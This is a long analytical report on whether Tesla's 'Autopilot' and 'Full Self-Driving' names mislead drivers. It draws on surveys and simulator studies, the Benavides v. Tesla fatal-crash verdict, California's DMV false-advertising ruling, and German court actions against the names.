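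Unlike Teoh's respondents, the people Tesla surveyed owned the car and had probably seen its warnings. The KBA had also written that October to tell German Tesla owners that Autopilot required their full attention, so many of them may have read the right answer shortly before Tesla asked the question.

The surveys also asked different questions. Tesla asked owners whether they knew they had to watch the road, Teoh asked people what would be safe, and AAA asked what the car could do. All three results can be true, because someone can know that she must watch the road and still believe that the car would drive safely if she didn't.

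In the AAA Foundation's experiment, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly described their role. That is also 98 percent, which makes Tesla's figure quite believable. The figure is a fair answer to the claim that most owners don't know they are responsible, but it doesn't show that they trust the system only as far as they should. After driving the car in the experiment, more than half of the AutonoDrive group wrongly believed that it would respond to vehicles beside it.

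Asking people whether they understand something is a poor test of whether they do. Moss and colleagues found that drivers who had used a driver-assistance feature usually said they understood it, but their answers to detailed questions about the technology or their responsibilities did not show that understanding. People who claimed to know the most about cars that drive themselves were typically the ones who overestimated current systems. The later poll by Tesla's own expert for the California case also found confusion among buyers.

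A small minority can also be a large number of drivers. If 2 percent of the 1.74 million people who had FSD in September 2026 misunderstood their role, that would be about 35,000 people.

In an IIHS survey of regular users, reported in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 42 percent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. According to The Autopian, this meant letting the system drive without having to watch the road. These were not the same owners as in Tesla's survey, but it seems that many people can know the rule and still feel comfortable breaking it.

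However, the IIHS results are hard to explain if names are the main cause. The figure was higher for users of Super Cruise (53 percent) than for users of Autopilot, although Super Cruise has a more modest name. It was only 12 percent for users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which has "pilot" in its name just as Autopilot does.

Differences between the systems are a better explanation. Unlike Super Cruise, the versions of Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist that IIHS studied required hands on the wheel. ProPILOT Assist also keeps working when the driver steers a little within the lane. Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car when the driver does this, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Drivers who can share the steering may feel more involved.

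The abstract of the 2022 survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, likewise concludes that a system's design appears to contribute to what users think and do. But three systems are too few to settle the matter, and because people choose their own cars, Cadillac buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways unrelated to the automation.

*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed drivers of such cars, about a third of them in Teslas. About 88 percent agreed that they monitored the car's performance most of the time. Only 1 percent admitted that they rarely watched the road, and another 1 percent that they slept. But the questionnaire began by explaining that drivers must supervise the car and keep their eyes on the road, which probably made them less willing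 to admit lapses. They also said they were more likely to text, make calls and eat with the system on than when driving manually.

### From belief to behaviour on the road

A driving-simulator experiment provides some evidence that overtrust changes behaviour. Singer and Jenness describe the 2018 German study, in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave people introductory material meant to raise or lower their trust in a simulated Level 3 system. Those with raised trust spent more time looking away from the road, were slower to take over in an emergency and were more likely to crash. Because Level 3 users are allowed to look away, the slower reactions and the crashes are more relevant to concerns about Autopilot misuse than the time spent looking away.

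A later simulator experiment found more limited effects. In *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024), 45 people received either complete or incomplete information about an automated system before using it. Those with incomplete information understood the system less well at first, and reached the others' starting level only after the half-hour drive. Complete information also helped people rely on the system appropriately, but it had no effect on how quickly or how well they took over.

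How a name alone affects what drivers do is the most weakly tested part of the argument. Neither simulator experiment tested names. Teoh changed only the name, but he asked people what would be safe and did not watch them drive. Singer and Jenness watched people drive, but they changed the training along with the name. Czupi and Shi plan to use their displays in a study on real roads. If they keep the reminders in the displays with descriptive names, it will again be hard to separate the effect of the name from that of the reminders.

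A strong rival explanation for overtrust is that the systems usually work. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with FSD users, many of whom said they had become familiar with the system gradually, through repeated use in different conditions. One called it "much better than me driving". Another felt it had saved them by swerving away from a car that had run a red light. A third had become nervous about driving manually. None of these reasons involves the name. IIHS notes that as drivers use such systems over time, their attention tends to fade and distractions such as texting increase.

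A misleading name might therefore do most of its harm before a driver has much experience with the system. Whether experience then corrects the false impression seems to depend on the driver seeing the system fail. Singer and Jenness describe two studies of adaptive cruise control that suggest this. In the first, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people accurate or inaccurate descriptions of the system, then had them use it on three simulator drives over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate whatever they had read, and those who had read an overstated description ended up trusting the system least.

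In the second study, Beggiato and other colleagues (2015) had 15 people drive a real car along the same route ten times over two months. Drivers tended to forget limits they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road. As a system improves, drivers encounter fewer of its limits and are likely to forget more of them. A Tesla owner in 2016 could expect to correct Autopilot fairly often. An owner in late 2026 might use FSD for months without seeing a serious mistake, and if she had taken "Full Self-Driving" literally at first, she would have little reason to change her mind.

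## The Benavides crash and what its driver expected of Autopilot

A lawsuit over a crash can produce evidence that surveys can't, because the driver has to explain under oath what he thought his car would do. *Benavides v. Tesla* was a Florida case about a fatal 2019 crash involving a driver named George McGee and Autopilot, Tesla's more basic Level 2 product.

### Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Model S from his office in Boca Raton to his home in Key Largo, about 100 miles away. Near the end of the trip he was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road that leads to a T-junction with a stop sign. Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the junction.

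Judge Beth Bloom set out the agreed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee had switched on Autopilot, whose cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. He was on the phone trying to book a flight with an airline, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone, bent down to get it, ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides and severely injuring Angulo.

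The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot showed a visual alert and shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. McGee agreed that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away.

The two sides disagreed about how much of the system McGee had disabled by pressing the accelerator. He never pressed it more than 20 percent of the way, which leaves Autopilot engaged. But 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard alert had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. A Tesla representative admitted that automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, would not have acted in a T-junction collision in 2019, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash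 Trial* (2025). Tesla said that the detections came from software running in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes.

### A copilot who would stop for a parked car

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for the car at all times, and that it would not stop for stop signs. He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*.

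A driver can believe both that he is responsible for the car and that Autopilot can step in. Bloom suggested that a juror might see McGee as the captain of a ship, who is responsible for the voyage but thinks his first mate can step in. Many drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiment also held both beliefs.

It is less clear where McGee got his idea of the system. He never read the owner's manual. No evidence showed that he had seen Tesla's 2016 video or heard any of Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. He said he had relied on information about the car and had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving hands-free. On the night of the crash he told police that he had been using "cruise control". This is weak evidence against the idea that the name "Autopilot" shaped his thinking, since people often use a familiar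 term for new technology.

In the three months he had owned the car, he had also received 23 strikeouts for ignoring Autopilot's warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on the night of the crash.

### How the plaintiffs connected his beliefs to Tesla

Angulo and Benavides's family argued that the car had three design defects: it let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which the system wasn't designed, did too little to keep them attentive, and didn't brake for hazards like the Tahoe or warn drivers about them. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

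Tesla's marketing mattered because, under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Bloom therefore let the jury hear Musk's general statements about Autopilot, whether or not McGee had heard them. She excluded statements that were clearly about the future or about fully self-driving cars, a limit that Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly ignored. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued in closing that the term "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

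The evidence about the name was thin. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said it could make drivers overconfident but conceded that she had no empirical data showing that it confused users. Teoh's survey does provide some, at least about the general public. Bloom's order cites a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. This appears to be the survey from which Tesla reported that 98 percent of owners knew they had to stay in control. If so, at least 30 of the 47 must have held both beliefs, much as McGee did.

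The argument about driver monitoring was stronger, because the plaintiffs could point to how McGee had used Autopilot. Their other main expert, Alan Moore, said that Tesla could have prevented the crash by disabling Autopilot's steering for a week after three forced shutdowns. McGee would have passed that threshold long before the end of April. Tesla had recorded his forced shutdowns but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

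Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim, which dealt most directly with Tesla's statements. For such a claim, Florida law requires the person who sues to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. The jury therefore never had to decide whether Tesla had misled McGee.

### Tesla's answer

Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions with the driver's foot on the accelerator. McGee had driven the road dozens of times and, by his own account, the car had stopped at that sign only because he braked. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted it to certain roads.

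Tesla also pointed to its warnings. McGee had to accept Autopilot's limits on the touchscreen before first using its steering, and the car reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel each time he turned it on. Bloom had ruled that these messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they didn't mention what could happen to someone who ignored them. The manual did mention injury and death, but the plaintiffs argued that it was hard to find on the car's screen. That argument is weak in McGee's case, since he testified that he had never read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

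According to Tesla, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. Tesla meant this to show that he was in control. But he was looking for a phone on the floor for part of that time, which shows that a steering wheel sensor can reveal little about where a driver is looking.

Tesla's best argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. McGee's negligence did not rule out a contribution from a design that encouraged him to rely on the car.

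### The verdict and the two totals

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Press reports give the award as either $329 million or $243 million, depending on whether they count McGee's share. Expert Institute, a legal services company, breaks down both totals.

| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
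| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla owes a third of the compensation, and the jury imposed punitive damages on Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had already settled a separate lawsuit with the plaintiffs.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial and settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits in the months after the verdict, according to Electrek. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

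Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court in July to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court applies that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, as Tesla wants, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla would prefer to pay no punitive damages, and relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case, the one in which Judge Scott had criticised the 2016 video.

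In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected a car to restrict where they used Autopilot, watch them with a camera or brake for hazards outside its lane. That may be true of the first two features, but a buyer who has never heard of either can still expect a car on "Autopilot" not to hit a parked SUV. Florida's test is about how safely a product performs, and most people form expectations about that without knowing which components are needed.

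The groups also warn that the verdict will discourage life-saving technology. Axios reports that automatic emergency braking has proven safety benefits, but that IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation such as Autopilot prevents crashes.

### Two trials that Tesla won

Justine Hsu sued Tesla after her 2016 Model S swerved into the median of a Los Angeles street while she was using Autopilot. In April 2023, a jury found that Tesla was not at fault (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash*). Tesla's defence relied on its warnings. It had told Hsu in the manual not to use the steering feature on city streets, and she had to acknowledge that the car was not autonomous before she could turn the feature on. Tesla also won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

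Tesla gave McGee similar warnings, so the warnings alone don't explain why the company lost in Miami. One difference is that Hsu was suing as a driver who had accepted Tesla's terms and then, according to Tesla, failed to correct the car. The Miami case concerned Benavides and Angulo, who were standing beside a road and had not agreed to any terms.

The evidence about expectations also differed. In Hsu's case, Tesla could point to a screen where she had agreed that the car was not autonomous. McGee also agreed that his car was not autonomous, but he testified about whether it would save him if he looked away, which the screen didn't cover. The Miami jury also had evidence of his 23 strikeouts, which suggested that Tesla's reminders were not working on him and that Tesla had the data to know it. It is impossible to say how much each difference mattered, since the two juries were also considering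 different crashes and legal claims.

### The federal investigations

The US safety regulator, NHTSA, finished an investigation of Autopilot about five years after the Key Largo crash. It concluded that the system combined weak checks on the driver with a high degree of control over the car. It also called Autopilot's name misleading, saying it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", and noted that other carmakers generally used more cautious words such as "assist".

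In response to the investigation, Tesla recalled its cars and changed the software, but it still let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for. NHTSA then opened a second investigation, this time into whether the recall had been adequate, and cited 20 crashes that had happened since the recall. Cummings thought the new software would "probably" have prevented McGee's crash, because it would already have suspended him from using Autopilot.

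The FSD investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 covers 2.88 million Teslas and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Electrek. When a car runs a red light or enters an oncoming lane, the software has made an error, so these cases raise a different question from McGee's crash. The driver's expectations matter only after that error, because they affect whether she is watching closely enough to stop the car in time.

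### What crashes can show about a name

McGee's well-documented case shows that a driver can know his role and still trust the car to stop for him, but not how often that happens or whether a different name, such as "Driver Assist", would have prevented it. McGee also described his expectations after a death for which he was partly to blame, so he had an obvious reason to emphasise his faith in the car.

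Carmakers must report crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, and Tesla had reported the vast majority of them by 2023, but NHTSA warned that the data were too limited to support conclusions about safety. A company with more of these cars on the road will report more crashes, and so will one whose cars send it crash data automatically. The 58 incidents in the FSD investigation amount to one for every 50,000 cars, but that rate is hard to interpret without data on how far those cars drove with the software on and how many incidents nobody reported.

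Even Autopilot's role in a crash can be hard to establish. A Tesla in Texas crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, July 2026). If the driver was controlling the speed, the system's name may not have contributed to the crash.

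The Miami verdict doesn't settle whether the name contributed to the crash either. The jury heard about the roads, the monitoring, the brakes, the warnings and the marketing together, and its division of blame doesn't show how much each one mattered. In a piece published by Marquette University Law School, a law professor wrote that the jurors probably accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and inadequate monitoring. If so, Tesla could have lost the same case with a system called "Driver Assist". The name might still have made McGee more willing to reach for his phone, but the 23 strikeouts are better evidence of what went wrong, because Tesla recorded them before the crash and could have acted on them.

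## California's false-advertising case against Tesla

California's DMV, which licenses companies to build and sell cars, accused Tesla of advertising driver assistance as if it were automated driving. Tesla's wording was the issue in this case, whereas the Miami jury didn't have to decide whether it had misled George McGee. In November 2025 an administrative law judge agreed that Tesla had broken state law with two product names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The DMV could bring the case without a crash or a driver who had relied on either name.

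### From the inquiry to the hearing

The DMV had heard complaints about Tesla's advertising years before it acted. In May 2018, the consumer group Center for Auto Safety (2018) wrote to the department's director that Tesla's marketing and Musk's public statements had made it reasonable for owners to believe a car with Autopilot was "self-driving". The group blamed Tesla's deception for two deaths and an injury.

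The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began a review in 2021. It told the Associated Press that state rules forbid companies from advertising a vehicle as autonomous if it doesn't meet the legal definition, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Under Review By California's DMV For Claims About FSD*. Tesla would have had difficulty arguing that its cars met the definition, because its lawyer had told the DMV in December 2020 that they were not autonomous.

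In 2022 the California DMV filed two accusations, the documents that open a disciplinary case against a licence holder. One concerned Tesla's licence to manufacture cars, and the other, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc*, concerned its licence to sell them. The DMV amended its case in November 2023, alleging that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not.

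Tesla asked for a hearing, and in its notice of defence (Tesla, 2023) it reserved the right to argue that the whole procedure violated its constitutional right to a jury trial. In June 2024 it tried to have the case thrown out, but the judge, Juliet Cox, refused. Claims Journal reported that she agreed with the DMV's lawyer, Greg Call, that the department should first have a chance to present its evidence.

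Cox is a judge at California's Office of Administrative Hearings. Judges there hear evidence and arguments from both sides but only propose a decision, which the agency that brought the case can adopt or change. The DMV therefore both accused Tesla and made the final decision, which is a reason to pay attention to what Cox concluded as an outside judge and to how a court may rule later.

The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) might lose its right to sell cars in California* (2025) lists the two witnesses the DMV planned to call. Melanie Rosario, a DMV officer, had investigated the advertising. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor and voting member of SAE's committee on automated driving standards, was to explain the language of driving automation. The DMV asked for both licences to be suspended for at least 30 days and for restitution to customers.

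### What a reasonable consumer would believe

The case concerned material that Tesla published from May 2021, mostly on its website. Besides the two names, the DMV objected to a sentence about a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It also cited a passage in which the owner would get in and name a destination, or say nothing and let the car look it up in a calendar. On arrival, the owner would step out at the entrance and the car would drive off and park itself.

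California's false-advertising law generally prohibits advertisements that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company can violate it with words that are each defensible, if ordinary buyers would probably draw a false conclusion from them together. An advertisement is not illegal merely because a few careless readers misunderstand it.

Cox applied the test to each name and reached different conclusions in her decision, which Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes. She did not find "Autopilot" "unambiguously false", because the word has an innocent meaning, the one from aviation that Tesla has always relied on. But a reasonable person could also take it to mean that the car doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention, and that is false. Cox wrote that Tesla's use of the name followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while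 keeping "some level of deniability about the intended meaning".

She found no such ambiguity in "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". According to Carscoops, she reasoned that a reasonable consumer would assume a feature with this name could operate without a driver's constant attention. That was untrue technologically, because the system needed someone to catch its errors, and legally, because the driver remained responsible.

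The finding that "Full Self-Driving" is false should be harder to overturn than the finding that an ambiguous name misleads people. Showing that "Full Self-Driving" is false takes little more than comparing the words with the car, which Tesla agrees needs supervision. Whether an ambiguous name misleads people depends on how they understand it, so a company can dispute that finding with surveys.

### Tesla's defences

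Tesla's main defence was its disclosures. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that a Tesla lawyer told the hearing the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that cars with Autopilot and FSD need supervision and are not autonomous. The DMV answered that disclaimers or fine print elsewhere do not protect a company whose prominent marketing terms mislead the public, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla’s Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*. The defence works better for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". A disclosure can tell a buyer which meaning of an ambiguous name is correct, but if a name has only one natural meaning and that meaning is false, the disclosure contradicts the name and the buyer has to guess which to believe.

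Tesla's lawyers also said that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. WardsAuto reports that they described "self-driving" as "aspirational". Cox replied that Tesla had written in the present tense. Her answer fits the sentence about trips with no action required, which says what the system "is designed" to do, but it fits the passage about the calendar less well, since much of that is in the future tense. Tesla had also suggested, however, that only "legal reasons" kept its cars from full autonomy, which would lead a buyer to think that the engineering was finished.

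Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" could believe that Full Self-Driving really meant full self-driving. This conflicts with its argument that the name accurately described what the cars would become, though lawyers may offer inconsistent arguments. The British survey for the Department for Transport counts against the idea that the public sees through the name, because "Full Self-Driving" was among the names that respondents most often got wrong.

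Tesla also argued that California had given "implicit" approval by letting it use both names for years, according to WardsAuto. The Center for Auto Safety's letter gives this argument some support, since it shows that someone had asked the DMV to act three years before it opened its review. But a regulator doesn't approve a practice by ignoring a complaint about it. The DMV also limited its accusations to statements from 2021 and 2022, so it wasn't trying to punish Tesla for the years in which the agency had done nothing.

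Tesla also claimed that the First Amendment protected its advertising, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. The US Supreme Court has long held that the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Tesla would therefore have to show that the names don't mislead anyone, which would defeat the false-advertising charge even without a free-speech defence.

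After the decision, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". That may be true of the hearing, where the DMV planned to rely on an investigator and an expert, but some customers had complained by suing Tesla in federal court. The test was also what consumers would be likely to believe, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence of that, because people who misunderstand a product often don't know it and so don't complain.

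#### Tesla's own poll

Tesla hired a polling expert for the case. According to Electrek, the poll found that the systems' names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Cox considered both Tesla's marketing claims and surveys of people who had seen them.

Electrek's figure is rough. It comes without the sample size, the question wording or a definition of "partly confused." Like AAA's 2018 poll, it also lacks a comparison result for a plainer name.

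Even so, the poll was a poor result for Tesla. The company had chosen the expert, and advertising can be misleading without fooling a majority.

### The remedy

Cox proposed to suspend both of Tesla's licences for 30 days, which Tesla called "draconian". The company had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, equal to about 11 percent of its worldwide deliveries, and its factory near San Francisco can build more than 650,000 cars a year. Cox answered that without the threat of suspension, she had no reason to think Tesla would stop misrepresenting its cars. She refused to order restitution because the case hadn't established a measurable financial loss and calculating one would be impractical.

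On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) sets out the terms, and its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) gives the outcome.

| | Judge's proposal, 20 November 2025 | DMV's decision, 16 December 2025 | Position on 17 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to manufacture | Suspend for 30 days | Suspension permanently stayed, so it would never take effect | Not suspended |
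| Licence to sell | Suspend for 30 days | Suspend for 30 days only if Tesla failed to deal with "Autopilot" within 60 days | Not suspended |
| "Autopilot" | Misleading | Misleading; Tesla must act | Gone from Tesla's marketing in California |
| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | False | Misleading; Tesla had already changed it | DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" |

Both DMV releases give Tesla 60 days, which makes the deadline 14 February 2026, though several news reports gave it as 90 days. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance" to put things right. He told reporters the department was only asking Tesla to brand its cars properly, "as they've done in other markets".

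*Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* reported that Tesla could comply by dropping the name "Autopilot" or by shipping new software, presumably good enough to make the name accurate. Tesla dropped the name. It also went further than the DMV's order, which concerned marketing in California, by withdrawing Autopilot as a separate product throughout the United States and Canada.

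The withdrawal also suited Tesla commercially. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that it steered owners towards FSD, which they have to pay for. Tesla may have had both reasons, but Cox seems to have been right that it needed a real threat to its sales. It had defended the name "Autopilot" through more than four years of inquiry and litigation, and gave it up within 60 days of facing such a threat.

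### Does one added word cure the fault?

The DMV required Tesla to give up the name "Autopilot", which Cox had found merely ambiguous, but let it keep the words "Full Self-Driving", which she had found unambiguously false. Tesla could keep them because it had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

There is a reasonable case for accepting the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." Cox objected that buyers would think the car could manage without their constant attention, and "supervised" indicates that somebody has to pay attention. People are also used to qualifiers that cancel part of a name, as in "alcohol-free beer." If "(Supervised)" worked the same way, it would make a false name accurate, though clumsy.

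"Alcohol-free" works because it names exactly what is missing, but "Supervised" leaves unclear who supervises. Tesla now also runs taxis whose passengers have no duty to watch the road, with remote staff on call, so a newcomer could think that Tesla supervises private cars in some similar way. In the British survey, adding "(Supervised)" cleared up only some of the misunderstandings.

The added word probably moves the name from Cox's category of false statements to her category of ambiguous ones. By her reasoning about "Autopilot", an ambiguous name can still break the law if reasonable people are likely to misunderstand it. She noted Tesla's changes of wording and said it would be no burden to make the company change its marketing further to clarify that the cars do not drive themselves. The DMV could have used that remark to ask for a new name, but it chose to accept the existing one.

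People also drop the bracketed word in conversation, and Tesla leaves it off the car's screen. The DMV's order covered Tesla's marketing, so it didn't change what drivers see once they have bought a car. Neither of the DMV's press releases gives evidence on whether the new wording made drivers more attentive.

### California's law on naming

In 2022, while the DMV was pursuing Tesla, California enacted Senate Bill 1398, which has been in force since January 2023. The law covers "partial driving automation", SAE's term for Level 2, and forbids manufacturers and dealers to name or market such a feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous. They must also give buyers a notice that describes what the feature can and cannot do.

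The DMV argued at the hearing that Tesla's terms violated "the new law" as well as older consumer-protection statutes, according to Trellis. Its case must have depended mostly on the older statutes, because the advertisements in the accusations dated from 2021 and 2022, before the new law, SB 1398, took effect.

SB 1398 matters more for the names that Tesla uses today. A regulator applying it to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would consider how a reasonable person would understand the whole name, including "(Supervised)". The DMV accepted the name in February 2026, which ended the threat of suspension. The agency judged that Tesla had done what it asked, but its decision was not a court ruling that the name satisfies the statute.

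The law has a practical advantage over the case against Tesla, which took more than four years from the first inquiry to a decision. It sets a rule for every carmaker in advance that the name itself must not mislead. It doesn't list safe names, though, and "a reasonable person" is as open to argument as "a reasonable consumer" was. The required notice, like an owner's manual, only helps buyers who read it.

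### Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV

Tesla sued the DMV on 13 February 2026, the day before its deadline and four days before the department announced that Tesla had complied. Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla had asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, which the company called "deeply flawed". Petrow-Cohen, writing in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Tesla as calling the ruling "factually wrong". The DMV said it would defend Cox's findings in court.

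Tesla could comply with the order and then sue over it without contradicting itself, though Electrek disagrees. Tesla couldn't risk losing a month of sales in its largest American market while it waited for a court, but it may still want the finding behind the order removed. The finding could hurt Tesla in other lawsuits, and it is awkward for a company that tells investors its future lies in automated driving.

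Tesla's main complaint is that the DMV never proved consumers were confused. Tesla can raise this in a California court, which can review whether the evidence supports an agency's findings. The argument has some merit against the finding on "Autopilot", which depends on how people understood the word. But evidence from either side counts, and if Electrek describes the poll correctly, Tesla's own expert supplied evidence of confusion. The argument is weaker against the finding on "Full Self-Driving", because there Cox could compare Tesla's words with what its cars did.

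If Tesla won, it would no longer have an official finding of false advertising against it. SB 1398 would still restrict what it could call a Level 2 system. If Tesla used a name like "Autopilot" again, the DMV could bring a new case under that law, which was written to deal with such names.

### The buyers' class action

Cox refused restitution, so customers who want their money back have to seek it in federal court. Briggs Matsko sued in the Northern District of California on behalf of himself and other buyers. In the *Class Action Complaint*, his lawyers, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, accuse Tesla of false advertising under California law and of breaking its warranties, including an express written warranty, which is a promise about what the product is or will do.

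By April 2026, a court had certified the buyers as a class, letting them sue as a group, and they were defending that decision before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They argued that they had enough evidence of "pervasive and misleading advertising" for the class to go ahead (Chiem, 2026, *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class*).

The word "pervasive" matters in such a case because buyers may have encountered different claims. If one had watched the 2016 video, another had read a tweet and a third had listened only to a salesperson, a court might have to ask each of them separately what they had believed. A product name helps solve this problem, because anyone who paid extra for "Full Self-Driving Capability" presumably saw those words when ordering it. McGee's case shows how much harder it can be to connect a particular customer with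 anything else Tesla said.

Electrek expects Cox's ruling to help the buyers. It may, but they have to prove that Tesla's statements cost them money, which the DMV did not have to prove. Cox had no measure of that loss. For a buyer who paid thousands of dollars for software that never drove unsupervised, the price is an obvious starting point, but the software had some use, so a court would have to decide what it was worth.

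Tesla argued against the DMV that "capability" described what the cars would do one day. That reading makes the name less false as a description of the cars in 2021, but it also makes the name sound more like a promise, so the warranty claims are harder to answer. Tesla's cars still can't drive their owners around unsupervised, and customers who paid for that future ability can complain that they haven't received it.

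## Germany, the EU and the change to "Tesla Assisted Driving"

California acted against Tesla's names only after the company had used them for years. European governments can act earlier, because Tesla needs type approval before its customers may use a new driver-assistance system. Germany had objected to the name "Autopilot" since 2016, but Tesla had not changed it. In 2026, when Tesla wanted Germany's support for an EU-wide approval, it gave up the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe within weeks.

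### Germany and the word "Autopilot"

In October 2016 the KBA, the German motor transport authority, asked Tesla to stop using "Autopilot" in its advertising. DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016) reports that the KBA considered the term misleading and feared it would give customers false expectations. Alexander Dobrindt, then transport minister, said that Autopilot was purely driver assistance and needed the driver's constant attention, according to BetaNews' *Germany tells Tesla to stop using 'misleading' Autopilot term*. The KBA had not issued an order, so Tesla kept the name. Out-Law reported that the company replied that no German customer was known to have misunderstood the name, and compared the system to an aircraft's autopilot.

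The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German association that takes companies to court over unfair competition, sued Tesla in 2019 over the web page where customers configured and ordered a Model 3. Tesla listed "Autopilot" there as included and offered an extra package called "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren", or "full potential for autonomous driving". On 14 July 2020 a Munich court banned both phrases as Tesla had used them on that page. The judgment, LG München I's *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), also covers claims that the car would drive automatically on motorways, come when its owner summoned it, and drive automatically in towns by the end of 2019. Each violation of the ban could cost Tesla up to €250,000.

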